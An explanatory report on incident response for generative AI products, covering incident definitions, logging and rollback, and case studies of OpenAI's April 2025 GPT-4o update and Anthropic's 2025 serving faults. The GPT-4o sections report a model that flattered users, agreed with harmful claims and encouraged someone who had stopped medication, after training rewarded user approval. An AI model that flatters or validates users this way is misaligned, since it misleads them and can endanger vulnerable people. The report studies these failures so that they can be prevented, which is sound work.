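# AI incident response procedures for generative products: logging harms, responding to them and deciding when to release

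## What counts as an AI harm incident, and how security teams respond to incidents

An AI incident response procedure is an organisation's plan for recording, stopping, investigating and learning from harm that an AI system causes. Most companies that run software already have a similar plan for security breaches, but it suits some events better than others. If a thief copies a customer database, the security team knows to look for how the thief got in, which records were taken and which accounts to lock. If the company's chatbot tells a parent to give a feverish toddler a dangerous dose of painkiller, the child may end up in hospital even though nobody broke in, the servers are working normally and engineers can't find a faulty line of code.

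An AI harm incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use contributes to harm to people, property, rights or the environment. For example, a child might fall ill after a parent gives a dose of medicine that an AI product suggested. Responding may involve both the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which offers it to users in a product. Sometimes one company does both.

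### The conventional security response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, has published guidance on responding to computer security incidents since 1991, according to Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its main guide is Special Publication 800-61. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025) is the third revision of that guide and takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 federal law. An incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system. A violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law, security policy or acceptable use policy also counts.

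Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, so stealing a customer database violates it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without permission. An attacker violates integrity by slipping malicious code into a vendor's software. Availability means that legitimate users can reach the system when they need it, which they cannot do if ransomware has locked their computers.

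The painkiller answer did not compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. Nobody read or changed anything without permission, and the chatbot was available throughout. The clause about acceptable use policies covers more cases, since a user who coaxes a chatbot into writing malware has probably broken such a policy, but a parent with a sick child has not. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples of incidents, and all of them involve an attacker.

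The previous revision, from August 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases. The table illustrates each phase with the stolen database and shows the corresponding part of Revision 3.

| Phase in the 2012 cycle | What the team does about the stolen database | Where it sits in Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Writes the plan, names who decides, keeps logs and backups | Govern, Identify, Protect |
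| Detection and analysis | Notices a strange bulk download, confirms the theft, works out whose records went | Detect; Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Cuts off the thief's access, then removes the malware and closes the hole, then brings clean systems back | Respond, Recover; Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Reviews what happened and changes the plan | Identify (Improvement) |

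Containment means stopping or limiting ongoing harm before anyone knows the cause. Security teams separate it from eradication, which removes the cause, because the two can be days apart. For example, a team can lock a compromised account within minutes and then spend a week finding out how the attacker got the password.

Revision 3 reorganises all this under the six functions of NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework, listed in the right-hand column. Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare, most were narrow in scope, and a team usually finished within a day or two, so it could work through the cycle and hold its review at the end. Incidents now happen often and recovery can take weeks or months, so lessons held until the review may come too late. Under the new model, teams pass lessons on as they find them, from any function to any other. The revision also drops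 the detailed instructions for handling an incident, because they change too fast and vary too much for one fixed document.

The older sequence still describes the work fairly well. Preparation, detection, containment, removal of the cause, recovery and review all remain under the new names, and organisations may use whichever life cycle suits them. Incident handlers now work with a wider group of people: lawyers, press officers, human resources staff, the owners of the affected systems and outside contractors. Senior leaders often decide whether to shut down a critical service.

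The guide lists AI, along with privacy and safety, among the other risks that should inform decisions during a security incident. NIST has since begun to look directly at AI's role in incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop that May, quotes the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for building AI incident response into "existing incident response doctrine". The roles Nelson lists for AI in an incident include the target of an attack and a deceiver working for an attacker or a defender, both of which involve an adversary.

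Sean McGregor, who co-writes the editorial rules of the AI Incident Database, drew the boundary differently in slides for NIST. He separated accidents, where the harm is unintentional, from security incidents, where the AI system is the target, and misuse, where somebody intends harm. Misuse becomes a security matter once the operator has put up guardrails, because if a hosted model then serves a request it should have refused, somebody got past a control. Under this scheme, the existing security cycle already covers much of AI misuse. The security definition helps least with accidents, such as the painkiller answer.

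### Three definitions of an AI incident

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that researchers who study AI harms commonly use three public collections. Each collection has its own definition of an incident.

In May 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the harms that qualify: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms is an AI hazard. OECD's *Name it to tame it* summarises the distinction as actual versus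 potential harm.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an event is an incident when someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harm, or "near harm", to people, property or the environment. The system need not be the only cause. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

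Near harm here means that the system started a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stopped it. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power. It usually isn't near harm if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because that safeguard is part of the system. A hazard or vulnerability that isn't linked to a qualifying event goes into the archive as an "issue".

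The third collection is the AIAAIC repository, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository reserves the word "incident" for a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that has become publicly known and that causes or could cause harm. The definition quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* also requires the event to have become public but doesn't mention harm, so the wording has probably changed over time.

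As written, the OECD definition requires realised harm, while the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC definitions also accept near harm. Even so, the two databases are not the natural place to record a dangerous answer that testers catch before release, as applying the definitions to four versions of the painkiller case shows. In the second version, a safety classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or acceptable, blocks the answer before it reaches the parent.

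| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester gets the dangerous dose before release | Hazard | Normally excluded; at most an issue | Not an incident while it stays private |
| The product is live and a safety classifier blocks the answer | Hazard, if the classifier could plausibly miss the next one | Usually not near harm | Not an incident while it stays private |
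| The parent reads the answer and a pharmacist steps in | Hazard | Incident (near harm), if a public source documents it | Incident, if it becomes public |
| The child falls ill | Incident | Incident, if a public source documents it | Incident, if it becomes public |

None of the three definitions counts the tester's discovery as an incident. Atherton and McGregor presume that model errors are not incidents if they stay inside testing and have no consequential use, even though a tester is arguably an outside factor, as the pharmacist is. The OECD could most easily include the discovery as a hazard, because its definition of a hazard covers the development of a system as well as its use. Its monitor would still miss the event, because it finds incidents and hazards by sorting news articles, and newspapers don't report on a company's private tests.

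These rules suit a public archive, which cannot verify events it has no access to, but they would work poorly for the company itself. A dangerous answer found in testing can warn the company before the product harms users, and only the company's own records can capture it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) has the published definition closest to what a company needs, because it includes both events that caused harm and events that could have but did not.

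A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the model's dangerous answer to the tester. A hazard is a condition of the system that could plausibly lead to harm if nobody acts, such as the model's tendency to get children's doses wrong. (The OECD uses "hazard" for both.) A team can correct one answer and close the near miss without fixing the hazard. Both belong in the incident log, an organisation's internal running record of incidents, near misses and hazards, with the evidence and decisions for each.

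The word "incident" can be confusing because its meaning varies between fields. In aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew puts out is an "incident", and it becomes an "accident" if somebody is burned. The OECD's AI incident is thus closer to aviation's accident. Aviation also shows the value of learning from near misses. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* attributes an eightyfold fall in aviation deaths since 1970 to decades of improvements prompted by incidents.

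Sidhu and colleagues point out that a broader duty to report makes more work for the people who file reports and the authorities who read them, especially if a person must review each one. This is an argument against defining incidents so broadly, but it applies mainly to incident reports, which go to someone outside the team, such as a regulator or a public database. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require these reports for a narrower range of incidents. An internal log can include more, provided somebody sorts it.

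Any count of AI incidents also depends on the definition used. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns researchers to check how each database is built before using it to count incidents. But it argues that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database that overcounts some events probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

### What a generative product is made of

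A generative product produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Its core is a model, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples. The deployer adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message ("you are a health assistant; never recommend a dose"). Safety classifiers check inputs and outputs. Many products also search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the request, so that the model can use a current drug leaflet, for example, instead of relying on what it learned in training. Some also give the model tools, which are other software it can operate to book an appointment or send a message.

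Any of these parts can produce the dangerous dose. The model may have learned a wrong figure, the search may have fetched the leaflet for adults, or someone may have accidentally cut the sentence about doses when shortening the system prompt. An investigator who looks only at the model may therefore find nothing wrong with it. Atherton and McGregor accordingly treat an AI system as the whole system, including its interfaces, data, human operators and workflows, and not always as a model in isolation.

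The same question can also get different answers. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, so two runs can diverge at any word. The earlier conversation and the retrieved documents may also differ between users. Even without the random choice, small differences in how busy servers group and round their calculations can change which word is chosen when the top candidates are almost equally probable.

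This makes testing weaker than it looks. Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous dose once in every thousand times it is asked. A tester who asks 500 times has about a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 safe answers in a row, assuming the attempts are independent. At a rate of one in a thousand, 100,000 parents asking the question would get about 100 dangerous answers. So an engineer who repeats a parent's question and gets a safe reply has not shown that the parent was mistaken.

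### Why the procedure has to exist before release

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 criteria for describing an AI incident to others, but state that they offer no specific guidance on corrective action afterwards. The security response cycle does set out an order of work, starting with preparation. For a generative product, three preparations are very hard to improvise once harm has begun.

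A company must decide before an incident who has the authority to switch a feature off. Nelson and colleagues want a response policy to state which roles may "confiscate, disconnect, or shut down technology assets". For the chatbot, the decision might be to stop all answers about medicines or to take the whole product down. Either choice costs money and cuts off people who were using the chatbot safely, so staff will argue about it. If the company hasn't settled who decides, the chatbot will keep answering parents during that argument.

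Logging must start before an incident, because a company cannot recover exchanges it did not keep. Sidhu and colleagues divide the information an investigator needs into technical and organisational context. Technical context covers how users interacted with the system, what actions it took and how its permissions changed. Organisational context covers design changes after release, the safeguards in place and who approved what. Because answers to the same question can vary, a log that holds the user's question without the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the model version may not be enough to explain the reply.

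Keeping full conversations puts users' privacy at risk. Conversations with a health chatbot are among the most private kinds of data, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from records that organisations had stripped of names. Organisations should decide how long to keep full conversations, and who may read them, before anyone uses the product.

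Teams cannot rely on logs alone to alert them to incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. The analysis covered service incidents in general, and the share may well be higher for harmful answers, since automated monitors cannot easily distinguish a wrong dose from a correct one when both are stated confidently. Users therefore need a way to complain from the first day, and a staff member has to read their complaints.

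The team must also have an earlier version ready to restore. Rollback, which returns a live service to an earlier version of its model, prompt or code, is often the quickest way to contain an incident because the team can do it without knowing the cause. To restore a version that worked, the team needs its prompt, classifier settings and document collection as well as its model. A team that saved only the model may end up running it with the current prompt, a combination nobody has tested. A first release has no earlier version, so the team's only fallback is to turn the service off.

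The deployer may not control every part of its product. A clinic that builds its chatbot on another company's model can take the chatbot down, but it cannot restore a model that the developer has withdrawn. Security teams face the same problem with cloud services. Nelson and colleagues advise stating in the contract how responsibilities are divided, including whether the provider may act on its own to contain an incident, for instance by immediately deactivating a service. A clinic would also want the contract to state how much notice it gets before the model changes and whom to call when the chatbot's answers go wrong.

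## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: a release approved despite testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, although some of its own testers had doubts about it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update the following Monday because the model flattered users and agreed with almost anything they told it. The incident involved no attack or outage. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from the days after the withdrawal.

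OpenAI published a much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, likened it to a good post-mortem of an outage. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

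### Sycophancy and its harms

A sycophantic chatbot flatters users or agrees with them excessively. If a parent suggests that two spoonfuls of painkiller are safe for a toddler, such a model is more likely to agree. OpenAI had already prohibited sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which OpenAI linked to mental health risks and to emotional over-reliance.

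Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that after an hour of conversation the model insisted the user was a divine messenger. Some of the best-known examples came from joke prompts, such as one asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, to which ChatGPT replied that it had potential. No one knows how many people acted on such replies during those few days.

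The evidence about sycophancy in general is better. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

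Most users probably came to no harm. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what people wrote about ChatGPT's flattery and found that many considered it irritating rather than harmful. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, and about 0.26% of users worried about inflated self-importance or a distorted view of themselves. These shares may understate the problem, since people who believe a chatbot's flattery are unlikely to complain about it online. Still, they suggest that flattery annoys most people but is dangerous for a few, a danger that is hard to detect from an average satisfaction score.

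### The four review steps

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it in May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small changes to the training separately, combined the promising ones into a single model and reviewed the result. The table presents the review in the order OpenAI described it. An offline evaluation tests a model on a prepared set of questions, without real users. An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares the results.

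| Step | What it examined | Result for the April update | Power to block a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | None stated |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some testers found the behaviour slightly off | None in practice |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help given to malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Good enough to pass | Yes |
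| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked the model | None stated |

Only the safety evaluations were launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result would stop the release until somebody resolved it. They mainly covered deliberate misuse of the model. A user whom the model flatters into a rash decision has no bad intent, so these tests were poorly suited to catching this kind of harm. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but mostly to track progress over time. More advanced models and risky new kinds of product also went through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully.

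Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a slightly different order, in which engineers made many candidate versions, then A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did its vibe check after these tests. If this order is right, the testers were objecting to a version that had already won the A/B tests.

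### The suspected cause

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers shape how it responds through further training. The model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which at OpenAI include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and increasing one weight reduces the influence of the others.

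The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

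An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.67 to 0.55 when users' ratings carry 30% of the weight, but loses by 0.64 to 0.70 when they carry 60%. If two separate changes each shift 30% of the weight to users' ratings, each looks harmless when engineers test it alone, but together they make the flattering answer win.

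OpenAI gave a similar account. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory (what it retains from a user's earlier conversations) and how recent its data was, and each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It called all this an early assessment. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries more bluntly that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

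The system prompt may have contributed too. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. An incident log needs an entry for each change to the training, the data, the memory feature and the prompt, as well as the test results for the combined version, because a single entry such as "GPT-4o update, 25 April" would not help anyone separate these causes.

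### The decision to release

OpenAI had good scores and a successful trial, but some testers were uneasy. It considered holding back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it. A week later, OpenAI said this had been the wrong call.

The good results gave OpenAI little reason to dismiss a worry about sycophancy, because no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that research part of the review. The A/B test measured whether users approved of the answers, which is close to what the new reward had trained the model to achieve, so a sycophantic model was likely to do well. In the first version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), participants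 rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

A trial can also miss how users' reactions change with repeated use. A user in a trial often judges only one answer, and a compliment that is pleasant at first can become grating after many more. In its first statement, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

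Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too quick to praise, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never entered the formal test results. In that case, the people deciding on the release may have read only that the model "felt slightly off", while their colleagues had a much more specific complaint.

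OpenAI also had a warning from outside the review. In March its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked staff to look into it. In an incident log, both the emails and the testers' comments would count as evidence of a hazard, and if the log had been shared, one person could have seen both before the launch. The log would also have recorded who approved the update and why, which Georgetown Law still listed among its open questions in July 2025.

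### From rollout to repair

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout | Release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout | Release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched early usage, internal signals and users' feedback; by Sunday it was clear that the behaviour was wrong | Detection |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt | Containment |
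| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, while teams met to look for the cause | Containment and investigation |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback, after about 24 hours | Containment |
| Friday 2 May | Published its long account | Review |
| Thursday 7 August | Released GPT-5, a model trained to be less sycophantic | Repair |

Users complained from the start, and the first containment step came about two days later. The prompt change was quick because it required new instructions but no new training. The rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults as it replaced the model.

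Neither step removed the cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, acknowledges that changing a system prompt is easy but affects a model's answers less than further training does. The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

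The rollback ended the sudden change in GPT-4o's behaviour, but the restored version was still sycophantic to a lesser degree. More than three months passed before OpenAI replaced the default model with one it had trained against sycophancy. An organisation that relies on rollback therefore needs a list of known faults for each version it might restore. Without one, it may close an incident while users still face a milder form of the same problem.

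Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI had told people that they had received such answers. After a data theft, a company can usually identify the people whose records were stolen and write to them. OpenAI would have had to find the users who had received these answers. A public post explains the fault to people who follow technology news, but it may not reach someone who stopped taking medication with ChatGPT's encouragement.

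### The promise to let qualitative evidence block a launch

The most important change OpenAI promised was to formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to stopping launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B ...", which would have reversed its April decision to release the update.

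OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and give more weight to spot checks. For some releases, it would add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try the model early and comment on it. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had expected the April update to be fairly subtle, and its release notes had too little detail for users to easily tell why ChatGPT had changed.

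One can reasonably argue against giving testers this much power, because "it feels off" is hard to apply consistently. Even trained specialists with written criteria disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated answers to people in distress as desirable or undesirable and agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Testers who judge a model's personality have less to base their ratings on. One correct warning also does not show how often the same testers worry about harmless updates, a figure OpenAI has not published.

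People can dislike a change that makes a model safer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained of losing the rapport they had built up. Testers attached to the old personality might well have reported that GPT-5 felt wrong, and if they had held a simple veto, they could have delayed an improvement.

These objections are good reasons not to let just any bad impression stop a release indefinitely, but weaker reasons to overrule a specific one. If the testers objected to exaggerated praise, OpenAI could have collected examples and counted how often the new and old versions produced it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. A rule could let a tester's objection pause a launch until somebody has measured the problem, or until a named person has written down why the launch should go ahead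 anyway. A pause in April would have had only a modest downside, because users would have stayed a while longer on the late-March version, which OpenAI gave them back within days.

### Later releases

OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. For GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. The A/B figures are more informative because OpenAI checked a random sample of answers for sycophancy, whereas the April trial measured only whether users liked the answers.

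OpenAI remained under pressure to please users. After complaints about GPT-5, it restored GPT-4o for paying users. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest scorer for sycophancy when it was withdrawn from ChatGPT in February 2026. For about six months, OpenAI had knowingly offered paying customers a more sycophantic model because they wanted it. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The version that won the trial in April had also been one that users returned to more often.

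New tests also revealed faults in a model OpenAI had already released. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default model of 15 August with its replacement of 3 October on evaluations created for the later launch. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the August model behaved as intended 50% of the time and the October model 97%. For other mental health conversations the figures were 27% and 92%. OpenAI chose hard cases, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use, but it had released GPT-5 three months after the sycophancy incident without tests that would have exposed large gaps in closely related behaviour.

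By June 2026 OpenAI had a method that depended less on guessing which tests to write. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how staff take recent conversations, remove details that identify the user, delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. Because the conversations are a representative sample, staff can count the bad answers to forecast how often the fault will occur after release. This suits a fault like sycophancy, which turns up in everyday conversations.

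Forecasts from simulated deployment are useful but uneven. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, including emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions, though not sycophancy by name. For disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. But for GPT-5.4 it forecast 10.6 answers encouraging emotional reliance per 100,000, about a third of the actual figure of 32.1.

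It is harder to tell from outside whether OpenAI now stops launches over behaviour, since companies rarely announce the releases they hold back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process" that the model had to pass before staff could use it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tightened its controls after an earlier incident and because of the model's hacking ability and capacity to act on its own. This is evidence that behaviour can block a release, but not that a tester's unease about a model's personality can.

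A release in August 2026 more closely resembled the one in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's ChatGPT update, reports a statistically significant decline in policy compliance in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of compliant answers fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so violations roughly tripled. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable answers during online experiments. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results disagreed.

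OpenAI had better grounds for this decision than for the one in April 2025. The online experiments tested for the harmful behaviour itself, the offline conversations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI published the bad result. But an online trial can easily miss a rare fault. Williams and colleagues found unsafe answers about self-harm in only 3.7 of every 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's traffic, so a trial would need several hundred thousand replies to measure a change with much confidence. OpenAI had promised in 2025 that a proxy measurement could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. This time it had such a measurement, on a more serious subject than flattery, and again followed the online results.

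## Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025: tracing worse answers to their causes

In August and September 2025, three software faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. No injuries were reported, but the faults were hazards, because a model that occasionally produces the wrong word could do so when stating a child's dose of medicine. The case matters for incident response because Anthropic documented how hard the causes were to find, and a company whose chatbot had begun to give dangerous medical advice could have the same difficulty.

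The faults lay in the software and servers that run Anthropic's models. Engineers change these all the time, so Anthropic had no obvious cause to suspect, whereas OpenAI could suspect its latest update straight away when ChatGPT turned sycophantic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, explains what went wrong.

### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic offers Claude through its own services and two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own software, but Anthropic aims for equally good answers from all of them. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are different lines of Claude model.

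| Fault | Began | Models | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 to 16 September; later on Bedrock |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus); 2 September (Sonnet 4) |
| The most probable next word sometimes disappeared | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5); 12 September (Opus 3) |

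The first fault was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had prepared for a coming version of the model, which would accept much longer inputs, even though these requests were short. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally caused many more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

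About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users of the programming tool were affected much more than others because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a server had answered a message, it usually got the follow-ups too, so one programmer could get poor answers for a whole session while a colleague noticed nothing. On Bedrock, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

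The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that made no sense in context, so a Thai greeting might appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. The fault did not affect Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms.

The third fault was harder to find. Its history began in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that on TPUs, with random selection turned off, the most likely candidate for the next word sometimes disappeared. They added a workaround, and later learned that the compiler, which translates their code into instructions for the chip, was running some steps at a higher numerical precision than others. As a result, different parts of the calculation could rank different candidates first.

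In late August the engineers deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a second problem. The software used an approximate method to find the top candidates quickly, and a compiler bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. If a model gives the correct dose a probability of 95% and the software drops that candidate, the model must choose from the remaining 5%, and it will state the wrong dose just as fluently.

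The bug came and went depending on how many requests the chip was processing together, which operations ran before and after it, and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5. It also found complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same cause. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change on both Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 anyway.

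### Why the search took weeks

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, as complaints became more frequent and persistent.

Willison (2025) remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, so some initial doubt was reasonable. The post quotes Anthropic's first public notice, which attributed 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 to a rollout of the software that runs the model. Anthropic had reversed the rollout for Opus 4.1 and was doing the same for Opus 4.

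IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), a copy of the notice with its posting times, shows that early on 30 August Anthropic marked the incident as resolved. The dates and models match those of the stray-character fault, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The routing fault reached its worst hour on 31 August, the day after Anthropic closed the notice. Before closing an incident, a team should therefore check every model that received the same change and confirm that complaints have fallen.

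Anthropic opened a broader incident the following week. Its status page for that incident, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults. The company normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to a small group first. Anthropic says these evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, Claude may write a faulty line of code, notice the error and correct it, so the final program passes the test even though the user sees a slower and clumsier assistant.

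Small faults are also hard to detect because chance variation in test scores can hide them. Suppose a test has 500 questions, a healthy model gets 80% right, and a misrouted question is only half as likely to get a right answer. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the expected score falls by about 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by nearly two points. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, the expected fall would be more than six points. A test would probably have caught that, but only if it ran at the right time and sent its questions through the same routing system as users' requests.

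The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so together the complaints looked like a random decline in quality. Anthropic knew complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change, which looked like ordinary maintenance.

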